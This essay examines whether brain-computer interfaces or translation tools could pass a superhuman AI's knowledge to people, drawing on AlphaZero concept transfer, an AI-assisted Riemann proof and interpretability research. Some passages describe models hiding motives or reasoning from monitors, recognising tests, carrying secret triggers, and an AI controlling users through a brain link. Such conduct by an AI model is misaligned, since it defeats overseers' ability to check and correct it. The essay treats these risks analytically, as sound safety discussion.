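Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola proposed an "exocortex" in *Coalescing Minds* (2012), an artificial extension of the cortex that would connect to the brain through many channels and learn by the same principles as the cortex. They argue that the whole cortex uses roughly one algorithm, and that its areas already have ways to pass information to one another. The brain might therefore treat the exocortex as another area and gradually transfer some of its work there. Two people could also connect their exocortices, and perhaps eventually merge their minds.

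An exocortex, an artificial cortex connected to the brain, would avoid the need for a translator. The main obstacle is building one that works. If engineers knew how to do that, they could presumably make a larger one and run it without a person attached, which would be neuromorphic AI. The exocortex therefore leads to Bostrom's conclusion by a different route, because the interface would be simple but the artificial cortex would be about as hard to build as general AI.

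Benson-Tilsen's prosthetic connectivity would link distant parts of the same brain without an artificial cortex. Electrodes would detect neurons firing, and wires or radio signals would pass each pulse to other electrodes that stimulate neurons elsewhere. More than half of the cerebrum consists of long-range fibres, which he takes as a sign that lack of space limited the connections evolution could provide. If wires take up less room than nerve fibres, they might add connections that evolution could not. They could also create kinds of connection that barely exist now. For example, signals from areas involved in abstract thought could go to the visual cortex, which might learn to spot patterns in a person's own thinking.

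Bostrom's reply is less persuasive here, since the raw activity of thousands of neurons would look like static on a screen. However, Benson-Tilsen calls these ideas pure speculation and recommends against trying them without much more study. The brain already has so many connections that a useful increase might take millions of new ones, and each electrode may kill some neurons. Electrodes also do much less than natural connections. They might be unable to inhibit a neuron, and they do not release chemicals or carry signals back from the receiving neuron to the sender, which may be important for learning. The brain may also already have all the connections it can use.

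Prosthetic connectivity alone links a brain only to itself, but Benson-Tilsen describes versions that add a computer. A program could learn to predict what some neurons will do up to five seconds later and send its predictions back into the brain. Or a computer could transform the neural signals in many complex ways and leave the brain to discover which results are useful, an idea he credits to Milan Cvitkovic. Neither method requires a program that can interpret the signals. But the scientist wants to gain the machine's knowledge of superconductors, and a program trained only on her own brain's signals would add nothing to what she already knows about them.

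Implants carrying living neurons might solve some of the problems with electrodes. Kacy Cullen's group at the University of Pennsylvania has grown neurons inside tiny columns of gel, with long fibres designed to connect to cells in the brain. A device at the surface could control the implanted neurons with light. Science Corporation is developing a related implant, which holds lab-grown neurons against the brain so that their fibres can grow into it. Living neurons form natural synapses, so they can release chemicals and, if they are the right type, inhibit other cells. One neuron can also connect to many others without a separate wire for each.

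The main difficulties are keeping the cells alive and getting them to connect usefully. The immune system may attack them, and engineers have limited control over where the fibres grow. The brain would still have to learn what signals from the new cells meant, so better contacts alone would not provide new knowledge. Benson-Tilsen also considers connecting a person to neurons kept alive outside the body, which would in theory be like having more brain. He asks whether large numbers of neurons could survive that way for long. Those neurons would also have to learn.

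### From sensations to ideas

The animals in these experiments learned signals for direction, distance, brightness and a particular sequence of light. A good choice brought a reward within seconds, which showed them they had understood correctly. The scientist might have to wait months for an experiment to show whether she had correctly interpreted a signal about a new theory. A simulation or questions set by the machine could give her faster feedback, but only on the parts of the theory that somebody had turned into a test.

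Suppose the implant delivers the machine's third number for each material as a pulse rate. Two samples that differ only in that number look identical to her, but one produces slow pulses and the other fast ones. If the samples also behave differently in a magnetic field, she could learn to predict that behaviour from the pulses. The rat experiments make this fairly plausible. She would then reliably sense a quantity she could not detect before, which might help her form a concept of it. But she would still not know why the number mattered or how it related to electrons, and a dial on a screen could have shown her the same number.

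An implant would be more interesting if it delivered thousands of numbers at once and the user learned to recognise patterns in them that no display could reveal. No experiment has come close to that. The evidence from simple interfaces therefore supports the claim that the brain can learn new sensations and new ways of controlling devices, but not that it can gain abstract knowledge this way.

The best reason for optimism comes from people who have been blind since birth, whose visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille or listen to speech. Tissue that would normally process images can apparently take part in tasks as abstract as understanding a sentence. But their brains had been adapting since infancy, and the sentences reached them through touch and hearing.

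## Interfaces that use language, pictures and teaching

The scientist could also ask the machine to explain its theory. The machine could write her a textbook, show its third number for each material as a colour on a chart, set her problems and use her mistakes to decide what to explain next. She would need no implant, and the machine would do the translating. If the machine is already a general AI, the interface needs no further breakthrough.

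Learning this way is slow. Someone who read 238 words a minute for 1,500 hours a year could get through about 107 million words in five years, and far fewer if she stopped to think. But a simple implant would leave her brain the same thinking to do, so it would not obviously be faster. Speed matters less than whether words, pictures and examples can convey the theory, and whether she can trust the machine's account of it.

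### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

Chess offers a small test of whether people can learn new ideas from a machine that outperforms them. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

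AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. For each position, the network's internal activity is a long list of numbers. The team took positions in which the search preferred one line of play to another and compared the activity along the two lines, *z*<sup>+</sup> and *z*<sup>−</sup>. They then looked for a list of weights *v*, with as many zeros as possible, for which

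*v* · *z*<sup>+</sup> > *v* · *z*<sup>−</sup>

at each step. Such a *v* is a candidate concept, because it separates plans that AlphaZero favours from plans it rejects. Nobody has to give it a name. The positions that score highest on *v* serve as examples of it.

The final version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes two filters the team used to narrow the difficult search for meaningful new concepts. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of it and checked whether that version then chose the right moves in new positions. To test whether the concept was new, they compared patterns from AlphaZero's games with patterns from human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced it better.

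Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles in three phases. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four grandmasters improved. The largest gain was from 0% to 42% correct, and the smallest was from 38% to 44%.

If the team spread the puzzles evenly over the phases, each test had 12 to 16 of them, so a gain of six percentage points could be a single puzzle. The study also had no comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles, so some of the improvement could have come from learning to expect strange moves. The team did not test whether the players won more games afterwards.

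Even so, the result bears on Bostrom's argument. Schut and colleagues transferred concepts from a machine's internal code to people without a general AI, and without first putting the concepts into words, because the grandmasters interpreted them. But the grandmasters had spent most of their lives on chess, and every concept concerned a board they knew perfectly. People might need much more than a few dozen examples to learn a theory built on unfamiliar quantities.

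Professional Go players provide evidence over a longer period. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. After programs surpassed them in 2016, players made better decisions and more often tried previously unrecorded moves. Part of this could come from memorising the openings programs play most often, which doesn't require understanding why they work.

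Machines may also drift away from human ideas as they improve. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65% in its deeper layers, which they describe as drifting towards "alien representations". The network may instead have already used the human concepts by that stage and kept only the information needed to choose a move. The study did not try to teach anyone what the deeper layers contain, and no larger teaching experiment seems to have followed the one with four grandmasters.

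### Knowing that a proof is correct

Mathematicians had a machine's result on the Riemann hypothesis before they had an explanation of it. When Levent Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November 2026, he published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no paper (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Alpöge had guided the approach, but he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

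Establishing that the proof was correct took about a day. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* compiling all 175,187 files, confirming that the theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, and replaying every file through the kernel, the part of Lean that checks each step. A second, independently written checker then checked the 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on. None of these checks found an error. According to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), Lean's community announced its "full confidence" in the proof.

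People still had to read a small part of the code. A computer can confirm that the code proves a theorem as written in Lean, but a person has to confirm that the Lean statement means the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein's verification page therefore displays the five main theorems and explains why their Lean statements have the intended meaning. A reader who distrusts Claude can study those five statements and rely on the checking programs for the rest, regardless of who or what wrote it.

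None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. Someone who understands a proof can say which steps carry the argument and whether the method might work on a related problem. Mathematicians faced a similar problem in 1976, when Appel and Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the controversy over their proof came from a desire for human understanding and had little to do with doubts about its correctness.

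The headline of TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) called the Riemann proof unreadable to humans. That was fair for the first version, which would take about 600 working days to read even at a line a second. But a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed Rubinstein's checks, appeared on 25 November and would take under three working days at the same pace. Reading every line would still be a poor way to grasp the argument, just as reading a program's code is a poor way to learn what the program is for.

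Rubinstein has also been writing a guide to the proof for the original Riemann hypothesis, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The second version, dated 22 November, has 265 pages, 101 more than the version from the day before. It derives the hypothesis from two estimates and one main inequality, which limits the size of a weighted sum over powers of primes. It also works through the simplest case in full. The guide doesn't prove the main inequality but reduces it to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright, and Rubinstein calls it a work in progress. A reader can learn the plan of the argument from it before anyone has written an ordinary account of all the steps.

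Many mathematicians evidently want that account. Hundreds of them crowded into the lecture theatre when Jack Thorne spoke about the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof might be mathematics' "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that experts at first took for a mistake. The comparison offers hope for understanding, since Go players later studied the programs' moves and played better.

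The scientist needs understanding more than someone using the Riemann hypothesis does. An engineer can rely on a proved theorem without knowing why it is true, because it holds in every case it covers. But laboratories have tested the theory of superconductors only on some materials and at some temperatures, so the scientist has to know what the theory assumes to judge whether a power grid built on it might fail in an unusually cold winter.

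### Trusting the interpreter

Readers of Rubinstein's guide rely partly on AI programs to explain an AI's proof. If the guide misdescribes a step, they can in principle check it against the Lean code. The scientist has no such code for her theory, and the machine that devised the theory is also writing the explanation. The machine might be wrong about how it reached its conclusions, or give a simpler account that people tend to like. In the worst case, it might leave out something it had a reason to hide.

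Some models write out their reasoning as they work, but reading it gives only limited protection. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers therefore want to translate a model's internal activity directly.

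*LatentQA* describes training a language model to answer questions about a model's internal activity. The method needs examples that pair internal activity with a correct description, and its developers had to generate approximate ones. Engineers who wanted to match private thoughts between two brains would also have difficulty getting correctly paired examples.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, mostly avoid the need for such pairs by using two copies of the model they want to explain. One copy, *V*, receives a list of numbers *h* from inside the original model and writes a short text about it. The other, *R*, sees only the text and tries to recover the numbers. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average value of

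‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖².

If *R* can recover the numbers accurately, the text presumably contains much of the information in them. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation in the numbers. A small numerical difference can matter a lot, so this doesn't mean the text captured 60 to 80% of the meaning.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to convert a model's internal activity from numbers into text and back. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", the text indicated that the model was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". They edited the text to mention a mouse instead, converted it back into numbers, and used the difference between the two versions to alter the model's activity. This changed the rhyme about half the time. The paper also reports signs that the model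 recognised it was being tested. These appeared on 26% of problems in a well-known coding test and in under 1% of ordinary conversations.

This interface translates in both directions between a machine's internal code and English. Its designers did not have to understand the code first, which again counts against the sixth step of Bostrom's translation argument. However, they built the translator from copies of the model itself, so it began with all of the model's general knowledge. As with translation between languages, general abilities seem to have made the system a better translator.

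Using copies of the model also makes the trust problem direct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that *V* may report honestly even when the original model would not, because training rewards *V* for putting as much information as possible into the text. They also looked for a private code between the two copies. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

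The explanations still contain many false statements, and the rate did not fall during training. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, *V* named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. A researcher can check a claim about the passage against the text, but has no similar way to check a claim about what the model was thinking. The team also acknowledges that the initial training examples introduce unknown biases, because another Claude model wrote them by imagining what a language model might be thinking about as it read.

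In one test, an AI auditor investigated a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Without access to the model's training data, the auditor found the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with the tool and in less than 3% without it.

Giving Anthropic's own judgement in December 2026, Lindsey said that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and that the company already runs monitors based on such tools in production. However, the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The audit results support this caution. If a tool misses a hidden motive more than four times in five, its detections can prompt an investigation, but a failure to detect one is not good evidence that there is none.

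The scientist could also use an interpreter that is independent of the machine. In *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, tsogt argues that weaker models can interpret larger ones because different models come to represent the world in similar ways. A weaker model might be easier to trust, but it would probably help least with the concepts it lacked. A much simpler option is the "J++ lens" that Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*, which reads out the concepts at each layer of a model through a single linear map. A linear map has little capacity to produce a made-up explanation, but it outputs individual words, which the scientist would have to piece together herself.

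She can also test an explanation by using it, much as the grandmasters had to solve new puzzles. If the machine has explained its theory well, she should be able to predict how compounds not covered in the lessons will behave, and a laboratory can check her predictions. This would probably expose a pleasing but false explanation, but it might not reveal that an accurate explanation had omitted a dangerous condition unless her test included that condition.

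### Whether a human-sized explanation always exists

Even an honest interpreter might be unable to give a short explanation, and mathematical logic rules out any general guarantee that one exists. In a system strong enough for ordinary mathematics, no computable formula *f*(*n*) gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof of every provable statement *n* symbols long. If one did, a computer could find out whether any statement was provable by trying every proof up to that length. Results that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing published in 1936 imply that no program can do this for all statements.

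The theorems people care about may not be like this. The Riemann proof shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days, so most of its original length had nothing to do with the difficulty of the theorem. The proof of the four-colour theorem has been harder to shorten. Appel and Haken's version required a computer to check nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. By 1997 other mathematicians had reduced the number to 633, which is a real simplification, but the proof is still a long list of cases that doesn't explain why the theorem is true.

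Researchers who study AI models have become less hopeful about complete explanations. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand fully how its models work, but Lindsey describes a shift over the past year towards more immediate safety work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team also turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. These decisions are stronger evidence about what a few years of research could achieve than about what is possible, especially if much more capable AI systems do the explaining.

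The length of the explanations is also a problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool writes about 500 tokens, or word fragments, for each token it explains. A 300-word answer contains roughly 400 tokens, so explaining all of it would take about 150,000 words, which is more than ten hours of reading, and would cover the activity in only one of the model's many layers. The team also suggests that some of the information may be "unverbalizable". For example, a model with a secret trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to state the trigger, even though other methods could detect it.

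The opposing argument starts from the fact that a good explanation leaves most things out. A physicist can explain why a heated gas expands without following any particular molecule. If the machine's theory predicts the behaviour of thousands of materials from a small number of principles, those principles are a short explanation, even if the calculations are long. But the theory might instead consist of millions of small interactions between atoms, each of which matters a little. Any summary short enough for a person to learn would then give noticeably worse predictions.

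The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can in principle understand anything that can be understood, because writing and computers can make up for a limited memory and a slow brain. A sceptic might object that no amount of teaching would get a chimpanzee to understand superconductivity, and that people might be in the same position relative to a superintelligence. Deutsch would reply that people, unlike chimpanzees, already have the general ability to form explanations.

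Their disagreement partly depends on whether a person who follows every step of an argument will eventually understand the whole. People usually get there by grouping ideas. A student who has mastered electron pairs can treat "paired electrons" as one item and use it in the next argument. This method works if the machine's theory divides into parts that she can learn separately. If fifty quantities all depend on one another and make sense only together, she could verify each relation without ever understanding how the whole theory works.

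A group can sometimes understand more than one person can. The classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem of algebra, took about a hundred mathematicians and more than 10,000 journal pages. The mathematicians relied on one another for the parts they had not studied. The scientist could divide the theory among colleagues in the same way.

She might also need only the part of the theory that is relevant to her decision. To advise on the power grid, she could learn when the material stops superconducting and how much warning the operators would get, and leave the rest to the machine. But somebody has to decide which parts she can safely skip. If only the machine understands the whole theory, she has to rely on its judgement or look for gaps by asking questions and running her own experiments.

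## What researchers and company leaders expect to come first

Some people have expected human minds to become superintelligent before machines do, or at least to keep up with them. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was "very likely" a much easier way to reach it than pure AI. He reasoned that the human brain already contains solutions to the hardest problems, so building on it should be easier than first working out what people are and then making a machine with all the same qualities.

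Vinge used "amplification" mostly for things like better workstations, groups working together over the internet, and chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, rather than implants. Vinge was much more cautious about direct links to the brain. According to the essay, a link of only 100 bits per second could help stroke patients, and the brain might learn to use it even if surgeons placed the electrodes imprecisely. But a fast link that added to the brain's existing pathways would be "vastly more intractable". Vinge suggested experiments in which the brains of animal embryos would form with a grid of electrodes in place.

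Unlike Vinge, Bostrom expected in 2014 that AI would reach superintelligence before people with brain-computer interfaces did. Both thought a rich new link to the brain would be very hard to build, so they disagree mainly about AI. The evidence since then has favoured Bostrom, because engineers built large language models by training them on text, without first finding out what people are.

Chess offers a small test of Vinge's hope. Organisers have held tournaments for teams of humans and computers, and in 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won a tournament that included grandmasters who also used computers. But chess programs kept improving, and a human partner now probably adds little to the best of them. A team may have an advantage only while the human and the computer can each correct the other's mistakes.

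### The case for merging with AI

Tim Urban set out Musk's case for linking brains to AI in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017). Musk thinks that nobody will stop the development of superintelligent AI, and that people who stay separate from it will become useless or "like a house cat". He would rather give everyone who wants one an AI extension, with a brain link fast enough that the AI feels like part of them. Billions of people would then share the power of AI, which would make it harder for any one person or machine to dominate the rest. Musk called a faster link "directionally correct", but didn't claim that it would solve every problem.

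Urban explains the idea with the limbic system, a set of brain structures involved in emotion. Hungry people say "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry", and Musk expects them to treat the AI's ideas as their own in the same way. Urban admits he grasps this only for moments at a time. Niplav objects that the limbic system is a poor comparison because it is not a more intelligent system with different goals. That seems right, since people can often resist a craving for sweets and the craving cannot plan ahead.

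OpenAI CEO Sam Altman made a simpler argument in the 2017 essay *The Merge*, saying that people and AI should form one team because two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. Altman called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" but defined it very loosely. People might put electrodes into their brains or "become really close friends with a chatbot". He thought it had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. These examples count against his argument, since a feed that holds people's attention for a company's benefit does not put people and AI on one team. In June 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*.

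Altman has also co-founded an interface company, Merge Labs, which has raised $252 million from OpenAI and others. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* describes Merge's plan to detect brain activity with ultrasound, using added proteins to make the neurons' signals clearer. Delivering the proteins would presumably require gene therapy, and no current therapy could spread widely enough through the brain. The first trials would involve patients, and co-founder Alex Blania says the work will "probably take many years".

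Blania became interested in interfaces while thinking about how soon general AI might arrive, and wants a device that helps people use it to understand more and be more creative. OpenAI expects AI to speed up interface research and to interpret users' intentions from noisy signals (*Investing in Merge Labs*, 2026). Neither argues that the interface has to arrive before general AI.

Futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects humans to merge with AI by 2045, says smartphones slow people's access to AI. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that he has become an adviser to Subsense. The company hopes to send tiny charged particles into the brain through the nose and control them with a cap containing magnetic coils. It has tested parts of the technology, including in mice, but has not begun human trials.

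Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, has a different reason to consider merging. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he imagined everyone having an AI that earned money for them, represented them in politics and sent them short reports. People who merely approved the reports would no longer take part in the decisions. If they became part-AI through "some kind of Neuralink++", they would understand whatever the AI understood. Sutskever said he didn't like this solution.

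Sutskever's proposal is especially demanding because a translating interface would have to pass the AI's understanding to the person "wholesale". But he offers it only for the long run, after powerful AIs exist. He would make the first powerful AIs safe by building them to care about sentient life, and would like some limit on the power of the strongest.

Most of these people have a stake in the answer. Musk has an interface company and an AI company, Altman runs an AI company that has invested in his interface company, and Kurzweil advises Subsense. The prospect of merging makes interfaces look necessary and may make it easier to justify building dangerous AI. Altman's public emphasis has also varied. The Nation (2026) contrasts his 2017 essay with a post from May 2026, in which he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people". Sutskever was not promoting an interface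 company, and his reluctance makes it more likely that he meant what he said, though it does not make the interface more feasible.

### How much of a hybrid would be human

Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, argued in 2005 that merging brains with computers would be pointless because a computer could have far more processing power than a brain. He argued that the biological part of the hybrid would be negligible, so the result would hardly differ from a pure AI. Kurzweil, who supports connecting brains to computers, made a similar point in 2001. He thought the connection would let people keep pace with AI for only a couple more decades.

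Suppose the machine half of a hybrid starts with as much processing power as the brain and doubles every two years. After *t* years, the brain's share of the total is

1/(1 + 2<sup>*t*/2</sup>).

The scientist's share of the hybrid's processing falls from a half to about 3% after ten years and 0.1% after twenty. De Garis's argument shows that she would add little thinking power, but it doesn't rule out her controlling the hybrid. She could direct it, as a captain directs a ship while supplying almost none of the power that moves it, if the machine carried out her decisions and she understood enough to make good ones.

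Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy replied in 2015 that whether a person's values survive depends largely on the extension's design. An extension that worked like the original brain and joined it gradually, as in Sotala's exocortex proposal, might preserve them. A very different program might change how the brain worked and give the hybrid new values. In 2004 Bostrom described a worse possibility, in which people hand over their skills to modules without consciousness until they no longer experience anything. Competition might favour the people who did so. Bostrom's scenario is a more serious objection than de Garis's, because people might keep up with AI only by losing what they had hoped to protect.

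Even a hybrid that kept its human values might be dangerous. One of Vinge's early readers warned that amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human.

### Giving an AI access to the brain

Niplav looked for a clear account of how merging humans with AI would make AI safe and could not find one. Most proposals would only speed up interaction, since a person at a keyboard can already rate an AI's plans, inspect its workings and correct it. If an interface makes a supervisor twice as effective, the gain disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable. People would also become the slowest part of the partnership, so developers who left them out might outcompete those who didn't.

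A link that can write to the brain would add a new danger, because an AI with harmful goals might use it to take control of the user. People have long practice at resisting manipulation through speech but none at resisting direct interference with their neurons. A read-only device would avoid this problem, though the AI could still learn a great deal about human psychology from it. Niplav also argues that an AI with different goals would have a reason to get rid of any human who could interfere with it. Merging would therefore be safe only with an AI that had already been aligned by other means.

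This argument assumes that the AI pursues its goals as far as it can. It applies less clearly to a system whose goals mostly match its users' goals but which sometimes misunderstands them, because faster correction could prevent mistakes. Niplav also thinks interfaces could have benefits, such as letting a person follow an AI's reasoning in real time. After weighing the arguments, niplav valued research on interfaces for alignment about 1.5 times as highly as before, but remained sceptical of it.

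In 2021, the philosopher Robert Long proposed recording people's brain activity as they judge AI outputs, which would not require merging humans with AI. Developers often train AI on such judgements, and Long suggested that recordings could provide more information from each one. A yes-or-no answer provides at most 1 bit, and a rating on a ten-point scale at most log<sub>2</sub>10, or about 3.3 bits. A recording might also reveal whether the person found the output funny, disgusting or exciting. One reader imagined 15 ten-point scales for such reactions, which could provide about 50 bits if they were independent, though real reactions overlap.

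Long's proposal requires only reading from the brain, perhaps with noninvasive sensors, so developers could try it before general AI exists. They would first have to learn which brain signals indicate approval, and some of the relevant brain areas lie too deep to record easily. Facial expressions and heart rate might provide some of the same information more cheaply. Even if the method helped an AI learn what people want, it would not help people understand the AI.

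### Forecasts for healthy users and the pace of AI

In April 2017 Musk said that implants were about 8 to 10 years from being "usable by people with no disability", depending on regulators and on how well they worked for patients. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* rejected this timetable. It cited NeuroPace, which started in 1997 and won approval for an epilepsy implant only in 2013. If Neuralink, founded in 2016, took as long, its first medical approval would come in about 2032. Regulators would presumably want much stronger evidence of safety before approving implants for healthy people.

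Musk's ten-year deadline is April 2027, and he will almost certainly miss it. *Elon Musk says Neuralink's brain implants could help people with paralysis* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes his ambitions in October 2026 for two implants, one for paralysis and one for blindness. But MIT Technology Review was too pessimistic about the hardware. It described technology for safely recording more than a hundred neurons at once as mostly at the blueprint stage, and within seven years Neuralink had put 1,024 electrodes into a person.

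The table compares some dated forecasts. The one for Altman gives the range of guesses he had heard, not his own prediction.

| Person | Forecast made in | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence by any route | 2005–2030 |
| Musk | 2017 | Implants usable by people with no disability | 2025–2027 |
| Ramez Naam, technologist and writer | 2017 | People start getting interfaces for reasons other than disability | Perhaps not until 2067 |
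| Altman | 2017 | Humans merge with machines or fall behind | 2025–2075 |
| Sutskever | 2025 | AI learns as well as a person, then becomes superhuman | 2030–2045 |

These are individual guesses about different events, and several come from people with companies to promote, so they are much weaker evidence than a careful survey would be. But they do show how much informed people disagreed about implants. Musk and Naam gave the same writer estimates about 40 years apart for the same article.

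Progress since 2017 is better evidence. The record for typing with a brain implant was then 8 words a minute, and Casey Harrell has since averaged 56 in everyday use. AI went from beating the best Go players to finding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician's guidance. AI has therefore begun to do work that no person had managed, while the improvement in implants has been in restoring an ability that healthy people already have.

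### Which has to come first

An interface that can pass thoughts directly can reduce the risks of building general AI only if the first such interface is built before the first general AI. This is impossible if the interface has to contain a general AI.

Bostrom's translation argument does not quite rule out the interface coming first, because engineers who knew enough to build general AI might finish the interface and hold back from building the AI. People could then merge with one another or with narrower machines before general AI existed. But other groups would have strong reasons to use the same knowledge to build it, so this period would probably be short unless governments or companies agreed to wait.

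Even if Bostrom is wrong and the interface does not require general AI, it would probably still arrive later. Musk's forecast was for healthy people using implants, which is a much easier goal than transmitting thoughts. Naam told Urban that an interface that could give someone the same understanding of *Moby Dick* as reading it would take a very long time, if it ever happened. Sutskever's range for superhuman AI ends in 2045. Bostrom's claim, if true, would make this order much more certain.

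An interface might also arrive after general AI but before superintelligence. This could satisfy Musk, who wanted only to keep superintelligence from getting too far ahead of a merged interface. A general AI might design the device within months, but trials would still require surgeons to implant it and researchers to watch for delayed harm. If the trials took five years and AI went from human level to superintelligence in two, the interface would be three years late. Slowing AI development could give the trials time to finish, but people would depend on the slowdown for protection until then.

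Once a superintelligence exists, it could help design the interface. The scientist would find the interface harder to trust than a machine that only writes explanations, since it could alter the judgement she uses to check it. Wait But Why warns that hackers might change a person's opinions through an interface without the person noticing. A superintelligence that had designed the interface might be able to do the same without hacking it. Musk hopes that the AI's ideas would feel like the user's own, but this would make the problem worse because the scientist would lose a clue that an idea had come from outside. She could ask colleagues without implants to review her decisions, but they would have to learn the theory in the ordinary way.

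It is also unclear what she would add. The machine would not need her help to improve its theory of superconductors. She could tell it what people want from a power grid and which risks they will accept, and make the final decision if the government insisted that a person do so. But she could do all of that with a screen and keyboard. The better reason for an interface is that she wants to understand the theory and take part in the work. That reason would still hold years later, so she could wait until researchers had good grounds to trust the machine.
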